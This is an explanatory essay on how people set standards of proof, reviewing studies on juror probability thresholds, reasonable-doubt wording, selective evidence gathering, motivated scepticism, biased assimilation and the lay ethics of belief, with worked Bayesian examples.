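Courts tell jurors which standard to apply, so one might expect jurors' thresholds to be similar. For *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) played a recording of a homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students. After the groups deliberated, the researchers asked each person how likely, out of ten, it had to be that a defendant committed the act for them to find him guilty. They compared the answers with those of 347 judges from an earlier postal survey.

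| Probability required | Judges | Jurors | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 or less | under 1% | 16% | 6% |
| 5.5 to 7.5 in 10 | 14% | 16% | 5% |
| 8 to 9.5 in 10 | 55% | 32% | 56% |
| 10 in 10 | 31% | 36% | 34% |

The medians are close, at 8.8 for judges and 8.6 for jurors, but the jurors' individual answers varied widely. Under the formula for thresholds, 0.86 is the right threshold for someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is about six times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The eleven jurors who answered 5 or less would have to think that a wrongful conviction is no worse than a wrongful acquittal. The 25 who answered 10 could never convict anyone if they meant it literally, because evidence doesn't make guilt certain. They probably meant "very sure", and other people's numbers may be just as imprecise.

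Jurors and judges differed more over the civil standard, preponderance of the evidence. The judges put it at 5.4 out of 10, close to its legal meaning, but the jurors put it at 7.5. This need not mean that jurors think it worse than judges do to find wrongly against a defendant in a civil case. They may just not have known what "preponderance" means. The jurors also wanted more proof for murder than for petty theft, though the law sets one standard for both. (Whether the stakes ought to matter in this way is a separate question.)

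Asking jurors to estimate the probability of guilt can affect their verdict. Of the jurors who gave a simple verdict before deliberating, 51% said guilty, compared with 38% of those who had to estimate the probability first. The students showed the same pattern. The jurors who convicted after estimating a probability had put it at only 6.8 out of 10 on average, well below the median threshold. They may still have followed their own standards, since people with the lowest thresholds are the most likely to convict.

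The wording of the judge's instruction also affects how much proof people require. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson recruited 200 people eligible for jury service from a British pharmaceutical company and gave each of them a one-sentence definition. One group read a version of an instruction from several American states that defines the standard as proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in important matters. When asked how much proof would make them willing to convict, they said 89% on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Another group read a definition in terms of doubt that would make a reasonable person hesitate, and averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

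Dhami and colleagues conclude that the second wording lowers the standard of proof. The averages don't establish this, because the second group had to say how much doubt would make them hesitate to convict. Someone who would hesitate at 40% doubt might well require a 60% or higher probability of guilt. The standard deviations are more informative because they suggest people agree much less about what the doubt wording means.

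The researchers also asked these two groups how well each percentage from 0 to 100, in steps of five, fitted the phrase they had read. Many accepted a wide range. In earlier studies that Dhami and colleagues review, one person's range could run from about 50% to over 90%. So perhaps many people have no exact threshold, and the number they give depends on how someone asks.

A single extra sentence can also change verdicts. *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* describes an experiment in which 16% of mock jurors convicted after a proper instruction on reasonable doubt. When the instruction also told jurors to search for the truth and not for doubt, 29% convicted on the same facts. It seems more likely that the extra sentence changed what jurors thought their job was than how bad they thought it was to convict an innocent person.

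### Which figures do people ask for?

In Stich and Nisbett's medical example, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it. Someone who hears only that 581 treated patients recovered has almost no evidence about the treatment. Hearing about another 1,000 recoveries among treated patients wouldn't help much, because they need a different kind of evidence, about the patients who went untreated.

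Justwan and Baumgaertner (2025), in *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior*, studied which kinds of evidence people choose to look at. They told 583 Americans that 100 of the country's 300 largest cities had ended cash bail for most offences, so that most defendants there no longer had to pay to stay out of jail before trial. To judge whether this affected crime, the respondents could open up to ten pieces of evidence, whose labels described the information but not which side it favoured. Four of the ten pieces gave the following invented figures.

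| | Cities that ended cash bail | Cities that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rose | 63 | 126 |
| Crime fell | 37 | 74 |

Crime rose in 63% of the cities in each group, so the figures show no effect of the reform. The other items were the totals for all 300 cities and the opinions of leading Democrats, leading Republicans, the National Rifle Association (a gun-rights group close to the Republicans) and the Center for American Progress (a think tank close to the Democrats).

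Justwan and Baumgaertner sorted people by how many of the four figures they opened. They call relying on one figure a categorical standard, and 74 people did this. It is sometimes sensible, since one counterexample refutes a generalisation in mathematics. Another 163 people opened two figures (a partially associative standard), and 328 opened three or four (a fully associative standard). Sixteen opened no figures and relied only on other people's opinions (an expert-based standard).

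People's choice of figures was associated with their political ideology and with their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. One question is about a man who trades the same pig twice, first paying $60 and getting $70 for it, then paying $80 and getting $90. It asks for his total profit, which is $20. The researchers estimated how likely different people were to use each standard, holding their other characteristics constant.

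| | Categorical | Fully associative |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 4% | 76% |
| Very conservative | 37% | 27% |
| No reflection questions right | 23% | 42% |
| All seven right | 6% | 73% |

These are large differences, although only 35 people in the sample called themselves very conservative. But the categories don't quite match what respondents could know. Everyone had already read that 100 cities ended cash bail and 200 kept it. A respondent who asked only how many cities in each group saw crime rise would learn that 63 of the 100 and 126 of the 200 did, which is enough to make the whole comparison. Justwan and Baumgaertner would still class her standard as partial. Some respondents classed as having lower standards may therefore have asked only for what they needed.

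Prior opinions are a bigger problem. Bail reform is a partisan issue in the United States, and someone who already has a firm view needs less evidence to become sure. In the beads task, a student who for some reason began at odds of 4 to 1 on the mainly blue jar would reach a credence of 0.9 after eight beads, while one who began at even odds would need fourteen. Their thresholds are identical. If the conservatives in the sample were surer from the start that ending bail raises crime, they could have stopped sooner for the same reason. The analysis did not take account of what people thought about bail reform beforehand, so it can't rule this out. (People may also search less when they like what they have found, but that is a different explanation.)

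Trust causes a similar problem for the expert-based standard. About half the sample opened at least one of the four opinions. Of those who did, 38% consulted only their own political side, 13% only the other side, and 49% both. People who got every reflection question right were more likely to consult both sides than people who got none right (64% against 34%), and they relied less on opinions overall. But none of the four sources is an independent authority on crime, so someone who doesn't care what a gun-rights group thinks about bail may still have great respect for criminologists.

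### How convincing is agreement?

In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) measured how much other people's agreement sways different people. They had 78 Americans rate 60 claims from 0 to 100, read four mock social-media posts about each, and rate it again. For a third of the claims, the four posters agreed and cited four different sources. For another third, they agreed but all cited the same source, and for the rest, they were split two against two.

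All but three participants moved further towards the posters' view when four people agreed than when they were split. The typical difference was 23 points, but it was close to zero for some people and over 40 for others. The difference also depended on the claim, as the estimates for posters with separate sources show.

| Type of claim | Example | Extra effect of agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
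| Something a witness could see | A mayor rescued a child from a fire | 33 |
| A fact that experts can check | Someone found a new species of jellyfish | 28 |
| Something experts can only estimate | An economic forecast | 14 |
| A preference | Flying is a better superpower than invisibility | 11 |

This is roughly how people should respond. Agreement is evidence for a claim only if people would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. This is usually true of a claim about a rescue from a fire, but no fact about superpowers makes the four posters likely to agree. Someone who gives weight to agreement in the first case but not the second may be applying the same sensible standard to both.

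People should also care whether the sources are independent. If each source has a likelihood ratio of 2, four independent sources have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, which raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.94. One source repeated by four people still has a ratio of about 2, which raises the credence only to 0.67. But on average the participants moved only about 2 points further when the sources were independent.

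That small average combines people who went in opposite directions. About 70% made no reliable distinction between separate and shared sources, while 22% found separate sources more convincing and 8% found a shared source more convincing, typically by about 9 points either way. These habits seem fairly stable, because people who made a distinction in the first session tended to make the same one on another day (a correlation of 0.57, though among only 23 people).

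Dev, who would have learned almost nothing from a second trial by researchers he distrusted, belongs with the 22%. The 8% may have reasoned differently about the sources, which would explain their apparent mistake. If four strangers read one article and all find it convincing, that is some evidence that the article is good. The separate sources in the experiment also gave much the same reason in different words, so a suspicious reader might have thought they had copied one another. People who agree about how much proof a claim needs can therefore draw different conclusions from the same four posts because they disagree about where the posts came from.

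### Reasons for religious and scientific beliefs

A person can also ask for different evidence on different subjects. The psychologists McPhetres and Zuckerman asked people how many times an effect would have to recur before they would accept an explanation for it. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia report that the religious participants asked for fewer repetitions when the explanation was prayer than when it was a scientific method.

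A single threshold with two different priors would also produce this apparent double standard. Suppose a religious woman accepts an explanation at a credence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 3. If she starts at even odds that prayer works, she needs two repetitions, because 3 × 3 is 9. If she starts at odds of 1 to 9 that an unfamiliar medical method works, she needs four. Whether she is right to start with such different odds is a question about her priors.

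Priors can't so easily explain why people accept different kinds of reasons. Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023), in *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science*, asked 371 Americans from strongly evangelical states to rate 19 reasons for accepting a claim from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Some rated the reasons once for scientific claims and once for religious ones. On average, they rated scientific evidence and consensus 0.44 points lower for religious claims than for scientific ones. They rated ethical reasons, such as "believing it encourages people to be good", 0.58 points higher, and intuitive reasons, such as what their heart told them, 0.48 points higher. They gave equal weight in both cases to how well a claim explains things.

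The participants thought a priest would rate religious reasons, such as scripture, 2.3 points higher than a scientist would, but their own ratings of these reasons differed by only 0.64 points between scientific and religious claims. Even for religious claims, they counted evidence and explanation among the best reasons to believe.

In another study, Metz and colleagues compared a religious and a scientific belief that the same person held about equally strongly, for instance that there is a God and that the Earth goes round the Sun. The 118 participants ticked their actual reasons for each belief on a list. They ticked 60 percentage points more of the scientific reasons for the scientific belief than for the religious one, and 47 points more of the intuitive reasons for the religious belief. They also said the religious belief mattered more to them and that they were less willing to give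 it up. On a separate question they were still somewhat more confident of the scientific belief, but the difference seems too small to explain the results.

The position a person takes on a subject also matters. In a third study, people who rejected the scientific consensus on topics such as vaccines and climate change often held those views the way others held religious beliefs. People who denied that God exists held that view in a way that more closely resembled belief about science.

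In *Varieties of Ignorance*, Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022) studied 2,524 Americans, most of them Christian. They found that people see not knowing how or why something happens as a bigger threat to a scientific belief than to a religious one, and are more likely to call it a mystery when the belief is religious. Lombrozo and several colleagues have argued that some beliefs serve mainly to represent the world, while others serve mainly to bind a group together or give comfort.

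Ordinary people seem to distinguish between beliefs that others hold because of evidence and beliefs they hold out of loyalty. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, contrast Jane, who has studied American politics and concludes that a Republican will win the next election, with Jack, who believes the same thing out of loyalty to his party. In three studies with 1,843 participants, people treated these as different kinds of believing, even when the claim and the degree of certainty were the same. One would expect Jane to change her mind if the polls changed, but be less sure that Jack would.

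If this is right, someone who believes in God because her heart tells her to may be expressing a commitment that isn't meant to rest on proof, rather than applying a low standard of proof. But many religious people think God's existence is a fact, and some of the reasons on the list are not evidence for that fact. For example, a belief could encourage people to be good whether or not it was true, so the encouragement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, even if it may be a good reason for wanting to believe.

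### The blue bus

People may also reject evidence even when they think it makes a claim probable. In a standard example, derived from a 1945 Massachusetts case, two companies run buses in a town, and the Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses. A bus causes an accident at night, and nobody sees which company it belongs to. Should a court make the Blue Bus Company pay?

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells compared mock jurors' responses to two kinds of evidence in cases like this: evidence that there was an 80% chance the defendant was responsible, and evidence of responsibility that was 80% reliable. The jurors thought the defendant about equally likely to be responsible in each case, but they were much less willing to find against it on the bare statistic, as *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) describes.

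The civil standard requires only that a claim be more likely than not, so a probability of 80% should be more than enough. The jurors must have wanted a different kind of evidence rather than a higher probability, since they accepted the same probability when it came from a witness.

If Blue owns 80% of the buses, the odds are 4 to 1 that the bus was Blue's before there is any evidence about this particular accident. If the companies instead have equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the bus was blue, her report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, and moves the odds from even to 4 to 1. The credence is 0.8 in both cases, but the witness's report depends on which bus was there and Blue's market share does not. She would probably have said something else if the bus had belonged to the other company.

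The philosopher Martin Smith has a well-known defence of the jurors' reluctance, which a post on Oxford University Press's blog explains simply. If a witness says the bus was blue and it wasn't, something must explain the error, such as bad light or a lie. But if you believe the bus was blue because most buses are, and you're wrong, there is nothing to explain beyond bad luck. On this view, testimony can support a verdict in a way that a bare statistic can't, however high the percentage. This would also explain why most people wouldn't convict one of Nesson's prisoners, even though 99 of the 100 are guilty.

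DNA evidence is a problem for this defence. A coincidental match between a defendant's DNA and a sample may not need any special explanation either, yet few people want courts to ignore a match that has a one in a billion chance of being accidental. Ross notes that some opponents of bare statistics make an exception when the chance of error is that small. But this exception implies that a high enough probability can make up for whatever statistics lack, so they need to explain why 99% isn't high enough.

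A more basic reply is that the defence may be correct about evidence but irrelevant to courts. Ross takes up Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's question of why such differences should matter to the law if following the statistics usually leads to the right verdict. Suppose there are 100 accidents like this one, and Blue's buses cause 80 of them. A court that always finds against Blue will be right 80 times, and one that never does will be right 20 times. Someone who prefers the second court has to explain what justifies 60 more wrong verdicts.

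One possible explanation is that jurors are considering the effects of a verdict rather than the quality of the evidence. If the court always finds against the Blue bus company, Blue pays for all 100 accidents, including the 20 it didn't cause. The other company pays for none and has less reason to train its drivers. A juror who worries about this can refuse to find against Blue and still tell a researcher, without contradiction, that the bus was probably blue.

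## Do people demand more proof for conclusions they dislike?

Nobody in the beads task cared which jar was in the box, but people usually do care whether a claim is true. In 1991 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike.

The same evidence can easily satisfy someone asking whether she can believe a claim but not someone asking whether he must. The first needs only one supporting fact, which almost any claim has, while the second can stop looking once he finds a flaw, as he will in almost any study. A teacher who likes the new reading programme might read only as far as the rise in scores, while one who dislikes it reads on until he learns that some pupils left halfway through.

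Psychologists call this extra scrutiny of unwelcome claims motivated scepticism. It is a form of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the methods they think most likely to produce it. She thought people could reach the conclusion they wanted only if they found enough evidence to support it.

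### The saliva test

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people demand more proof for conclusions they dislike. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a newspaper article in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert describes one of their experiments. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and told the others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The participants for whom this was bad news waited much longer before they accepted the result, were more likely to repeat the test, and rated it as less accurate.

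In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. The information strongly suggested that he was unintelligent. Participants who disliked him stopped after a few cards, but those who liked him kept turning them over.

These are good measures because Ditto and Lopez could record how much evidence participants wanted before stopping, rather than ask them to describe their own standards, which people may not know. But, as with the beads, people can stop at different points for different reasons.

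### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied how people on opposite sides respond to the same mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side had the better study overall.

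The students rated both studies on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the students' average ratings in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

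Lord and colleagues called this pattern biased assimilation. They also reported attitude polarisation. After everyone had read the same two studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further towards it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further away. Attitude polarisation made the experiment famous, but it has held up much less well than biased assimilation.

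The students estimated their own change of mind, so one who said "this made me more opposed" may only have been restating that she was opposed. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) reports four studies that again found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarisation in the changes people reported. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and afterwards has found polarisation. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concludes that some people, but not many, become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

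The other problem is that every student read the same mixture of studies, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got very similar ratings. Supporters rated the study finding deterrence as 3.2 points better done than the other, and opponents rated it as 2.8 points worse. Both groups again said they had become more extreme. But Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other people to read different combinations, such as two studies finding deterrence or two finding none.

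These comparisons showed no sign that unwelcome evidence shifts people's views in the opposite direction. According to the corrected figures in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, death penalty supporters who read two studies finding a deterrent effect would end up 0.68 points more favourable to the penalty, on a seven-point scale, than supporters who read two studies finding none. The difference for opponents was only 0.23 points, and the studies may not have changed their views at all.

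People's beliefs about whether the death penalty reduces crime changed more. Each study that found no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about 0.5 points, while each study that found deterrence raised it by only 0.1. Liberals' belief rose by 0.3 for each study that found deterrence and fell by 0.2 for each that found none. Unwelcome studies had, if anything, the larger effect, so people can evidently call a study poor and still learn from it. But there were only 121 conservatives, and people who already agree with a claim have less room to move further towards it.

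Biased ratings are common outside this experiment too. In 2019 Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments in which people judged political information that was identical except for which side it favoured. People judged it more harshly when it favoured the other side, and liberals and conservatives did so to about the same degree. The average effect was modest, a correlation of roughly 0.25. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats the effect as well established and notes that people also judge experts this way.

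### Suspicion without a wish

A chemist who reads that someone has turned lead into gold in a kitchen will look for the mistake, even if she would like the claim to be true. She already thought such a thing very unlikely, and an error by the cook is a more likely explanation. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe the usual explanation for Lord and colleagues' result as a tendency to scrutinise arguments that conflict with one's prior beliefs. That description fits the chemist too, and it doesn't refer to what people wish were true.

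People may doubt a conclusion because it conflicts with what they already believe, rather than because they dislike it. Jonathan Koehler argued for this explanation in 1993. He asked science graduate students, and then parapsychologists and sceptics about the paranormal, to judge research reports. They rated reports that agreed with their beliefs as better, and Koehler argued that Bayes' theorem might justify this. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand extended the criticism to political experiments in 2020. When researchers reverse a study's result, they change both whether a reader likes it and whether it fits what she already believes. Druckman and McGrath reached a similar conclusion in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), arguing that much of this evidence is equally consistent with a rival explanation.

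Biased ratings could arise even among readers who don't care which conclusion is true. Suppose a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. A reader thinks any given study is 80% likely to be sound, and she is 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder. She therefore expects a sound study to find deterrence with a probability of 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a flawed one with a probability of 50%. If a study finds deterrence, her confidence that it is sound rises from 80% to 87%. If it finds none, her confidence falls to 59%. A reader who is only 10% confident in deterrence will rate the two studies the other way round. Each reader gives the higher rating to the study that supports her existing view, which is the pattern known as biased assimilation.

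After reading both studies, however, the first reader should be as confident of deterrence as she was before, because one study multiplies her odds by about 4.6 and the other divides them by the same amount. Those figures already allow for the chance that either study is flawed. If she lowered her opinion of the second study because its result surprised her, and then used that lower opinion to decide how much the result should move her, she would mistakenly count her prior twice. Her credence would rise from 0.9 to about 0.95 on balanced evidence, while the other reader's, through the same mistake, would fall from 0.1 to about 0.05.

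Lord and colleagues had much the same mistake in mind. They accepted that people may reasonably doubt a surprising result, but objected when people then used the evidence to strengthen the belief that had made them doubt it. Polarisation would therefore be better evidence of irrationality than biased ratings are, but later researchers mostly failed to find polarisation.

The saliva test has the same ambiguity, because participants who felt well presumably expected to be healthy and would have found the bad result surprising too. In a hypothetical case, Ella and Finn each take a test that is right 90% of the time. They can repeat the test, and its errors are independent. Ella is fairly sure that she is healthy, and she needs the same level of confidence to accept good or bad news. Finn has no idea whether he is healthy, but he requires much more proof of bad news than of good.

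| | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for being healthy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Threshold for accepting "healthy" | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Threshold for accepting "deficient" | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Credence in "healthy" after one good result | 0.988 | 0.900 |
| Credence in "deficient" after one bad result | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| After two bad results | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| After three bad results | 0.988 | 0.999 |

Both of them accept a good result immediately but accept a bad one only after getting it three times. Only Finn has a double standard, though nobody could tell that by watching them take the test.

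### Separating wishes from priors

One way to separate the two explanations is to study people who want one outcome but expect another. Before the 2016 American presidential election, many people who wanted Donald Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to win. Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay gave about 900 Americans new polling results and asked them to revise their forecasts. People revised their forecasts more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not the polls also matched what they expected. This is some of the better evidence that wishes matter. Tappin later wrote the 2020 critique, so he is unlikely to have been determined to defend motivated reasoning. Earlier laboratory experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it had given mixed results.

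Another approach is to hide the result from some participants. Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* (2024) reports four studies with 4,010 participants. Some rated the quality of a political study before they knew what it had found, and others rated it afterwards. The first group's ratings served as a benchmark for the second's. Celniker and Ditto also modelled people's preferences separately from their prior beliefs, and concluded that each independently biased the ratings.

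Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, points out that a surprising result can reasonably make someone suspect a mistake that the description of the method didn't mention. This could explain the effect of prior beliefs, but not why preferences matter among people with the same prior beliefs, unless the researchers measured those beliefs imperfectly, which they probably did to some extent. A few questions can't capture everything a person has read about a policy, and if people who like the policy have also read more in its favour, some of the effect of their reading will look like an effect of their preferences.

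Jettinghoff instead tested people with information too weak to prove much. He had 336 Americans read about an economic study, one citizen's experience, an opinion poll and a pastor's view, all of which supported the same side on whether banning concealed handguns makes communities safer. For each item, he asked whether a completely logical truth seeker would use it as evidence. People said yes 49% of the time when the item supported their view and 18% of the time when it didn't. In a later experiment about taxing the wealthy, the figures were 34% and 17%. Participants promoted welcome anecdotes and, to a greater extent, rejected unwelcome science.

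He argues that a strong prior might justify doubting a study but can't turn one person's story into evidence about a whole country. This is a good argument, though perhaps not decisive. An opinion poll is evidence about whether gun bans work only if the public is a good judge of the question. Someone who is already confident that bans work, and learns that most people support them, gains some reason to think the public judges well. So the calculation about sound and flawed studies applies to polls too, and a person with no preference about the answer could give more credit to the poll that matches her belief. It seems unlikely that many participants reasoned this way, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

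*Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026) reports the results that are hardest to reconcile with the Bayesian explanation. In five experiments, 7,040 people read research abstracts that were identical except for how morally welcome their conclusions were. Readers who took offence were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible and to deny that the question was empirical. They were also more likely to endorse contradictory complaints, such as that the samples were too small but anecdotes are more informative than data, or that the findings were both preposterous and already known.

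A low prior explains why a reader would find a result preposterous, but not why she would also call it old news, since she would have expected old news to be true. The complaints look more like a search for any available objection, which Gilovich's second question would lead to. However, angry people may tick every criticism on a list without meaning them all, so these answers could reflect hostility to the researchers as much as a higher standard of proof.

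### Telling true from false, and leaning towards "true"

A person can accept too many false claims because she can't tell them from true ones, or because she is too ready to say "true". Signal detection theory separately measures her discrimination, which is how well she tells true claims from false ones, and her criterion, which is how strong the signs of truth must be before she says "true".

Suppose a reader sees 100 true and 100 false headlines that favour her party, and another 100 of each that favour the other party.

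| Headlines | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Correct answers | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour her party | 91 | 37 | 77% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Favour the other party | 63 | 9 | 77% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The usual formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where H is the proportion of true headlines she accepts, F is the proportion of false ones she accepts, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to say "true". This reader discriminates equally well in both cases and gets the same number of answers right, but she is much readier to believe headlines that favour her own party. If researchers had shown her only false headlines, she would have seemed merely gullible about her own side, and they would have missed how many true headlines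 from the other side she rejects.

Studies of political news mostly find that people demand more proof for conclusions they dislike. Cédric Batailler and colleagues reanalysed several sets of data in 2022 and found that people had a lower threshold for judging news true when it suited their politics. In 2025 Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay published a meta-analysis of 67 articles, covering about 194,000 people in 40 countries. People told true news from false quite well, and erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. They were not detectably better or worse at telling the two apart when the news suited their politics, but they were considerably more sceptical of news that favoured the other side.

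A preference for one answer can also be mistaken for a difference in reasoning ability. McKenna and Dunning (2024) had 2,799 people interpret figures from research on gun control. In the first two of their three studies, people more often reached the right conclusion when the figures agreed with their politics. They may not have reasoned any better, because anyone who leans towards one answer will be right more often when that answer is correct.

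Signal detection doesn't settle the dispute about priors, however, because a prior also affects where the criterion should be. By the earlier formula for thresholds, a person should accept a headline when

likelihood ratio > (w / r) × (prior odds that the headline is false)

If the reader in the table thinks false beliefs are as bad as true ones are good, w / r is 1. Suppose she also thinks that 70% of the other party's headlines are false, but only 30% of her own party's. She should then require a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for the other party's headlines and 0.43 for her own party's, which would give exactly the answers in the table. She would be wrong about how many of each party's headlines are false, since half of each were true, but she would be applying the same standard of proof to both.

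### Isolated demands for rigour

In a 2014 essay, "Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor", the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls one kind of double standard an "isolated demand for rigor". He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher John Perry. Heraclitus held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Suppose someone takes Heraclitus's ox and argues that it isn't the one he bought, because it has changed since then. Heraclitus would presumably adopt a less strict view of identity to get the ox back.

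Alexander objects to strict standards only when people apply them selectively. A person who doubts all surveys because people lie in them may be too cautious, but she is consistent. Her demand is isolated if she mentions the lying only when she dislikes what a survey found. Such demands are hard to answer because the criticism is often true, as people do lie in surveys.

This suggests that people can test an objection to a piece of evidence by asking whether they would also raise it against equally strong evidence for the other side. One of the invented studies in the death-penalty experiment compared ten pairs of neighbouring states and found that the murder rate was higher in the state with the death penalty in eight of them. Its fictional critics complained that a different ten pairs might have given the opposite result. That complaint is reasonable, because if the death penalty made no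 difference and each pair were like a coin toss, there would be about a 5% chance that at least eight pairs would point that way. But it would be just as reasonable if the murder rate had been lower in eight of the ten states with the death penalty, so an opponent of the death penalty who makes the complaint in one case should make it in the other.

The test has to allow for reasonable differences in priors. An objection to the strength of the evidence, such as "ten pairs of states are too few," applies equally to both results. But someone can fairly say "I won't change my mind because of one study when a dozen others found the opposite" about only one of the results, because that objection depends on what was already known. They need to be able to name the dozen studies, and should accept the same reply from someone whose dozen studies found the reverse.

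An objection that fails the test may still be correct. Ten pairs of states may be too few even if the critic noticed only because she disliked the answer. But to be consistent, she has to put a little more trust in the unwelcome study or a little less in similar studies that support her view.

### Considering the opposite

Lord and Lepper repeated the death-penalty experiment with Elizabeth Preston in 1984, this time asking some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking for objectivity made little difference, but "consider the opposite" removed the bias from the ratings. People who think they are already being fair don't know what to change when told to be fair, but the second instruction gives them something specific to do.

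Asking people to consider alternatives can fail if they are asked for too many. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that asking people to think of many ways an event could have ended differently worsened hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew all along how things would turn out. People find it hard to think of ten alternatives, and seem to take the difficulty as a sign that there weren't any.

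In two experiments, Jettinghoff asked half of the participants to commit to which kinds of source count as evidence before they read anything about the effects of taxing the wealthy. Nearly all of them accepted a large economic study, and about 39% accepted one person's experience of looking for work. Afterwards, they were no longer significantly more likely to treat anecdotes and polls as evidence when they liked the conclusion. But they still rejected the economic study more often when they disliked its result, and in the second experiment they did so about as much as people who hadn't made the commitment. They also remained more willing to share information on social media when it supported what they wanted to believe.

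The part that remained is also the easiest to explain by priors. If Ella doubts a result because it conflicts with good evidence she already has, an instruction that stops her from doubting it would make her judgement worse. She can safely judge the method separately from the result, which is easiest before she knows the result. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) presents blinding as a remedy as well as a test. Some journals already use a version of it called a registered report, in which reviewers decide whether a study is worth publishing before the researchers have collected any data.

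## Should what is at stake change how much evidence is enough?

A man who demands extra proof before believing that his friend is a criminal may be engaging in motivated reasoning, but he may also think that a good friend ought to demand it. Psychologists have usually assumed that people want to believe only what the evidence supports, and that they don't notice when they fail. But ordinary people have their own norms for forming beliefs, and by these norms they sometimes ought to be biased. Cusimano and Lombrozo call these norms the lay ethics of belief in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*.

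### The accused friend

Adam and John grew up together and are still close friends. A few months after they leave for different colleges, the police find a small bag of cocaine in John's room. John says it isn't his and asks Adam to believe him. Then Adam learns that John has no roommate, spends time with known drug dealers and often misses class. What should Adam believe?

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, gave 839 Americans either this story or one of five others. Participants first imagined that an advanced AI had scanned everything in Adam's mind, and said how likely the AI would think it was that John was innocent. Next they gave the highest and lowest estimates that would fit the evidence, once for the AI and once for Adam. Finally, they said what Adam ought to believe. The AI had all of Adam's evidence but none of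 his obligations, so anyone who thought that only evidence mattered should have given the same answer for both.

The table shows participants' average answers, expressed as the probability of the claim that would be morally better to believe. The last column gives the share of participants who recommended a belief more optimistic than any they had said the evidence allowed.

| Claim | What the evidence supports | What the person ought to believe | Went beyond the evidence |
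|---|---|---|---|
| A school bully will behave well tomorrow | 17% | 25% | 13% |
| A husband will survive his cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
| A friend is innocent | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| A newlywed couple will stay together | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| A Black stranger is not dangerous | 30% | 39% | 14% |
| A woman at a clinic is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30% | 31% | 8% |

Just over half of the participants recommended more optimism than they thought the evidence supported. The gap was small for Adam, but his case is especially informative because nothing he believes can change whose cocaine it was. A husband's optimism, by contrast, might help his marriage last, which would be a reason to expect it to last.

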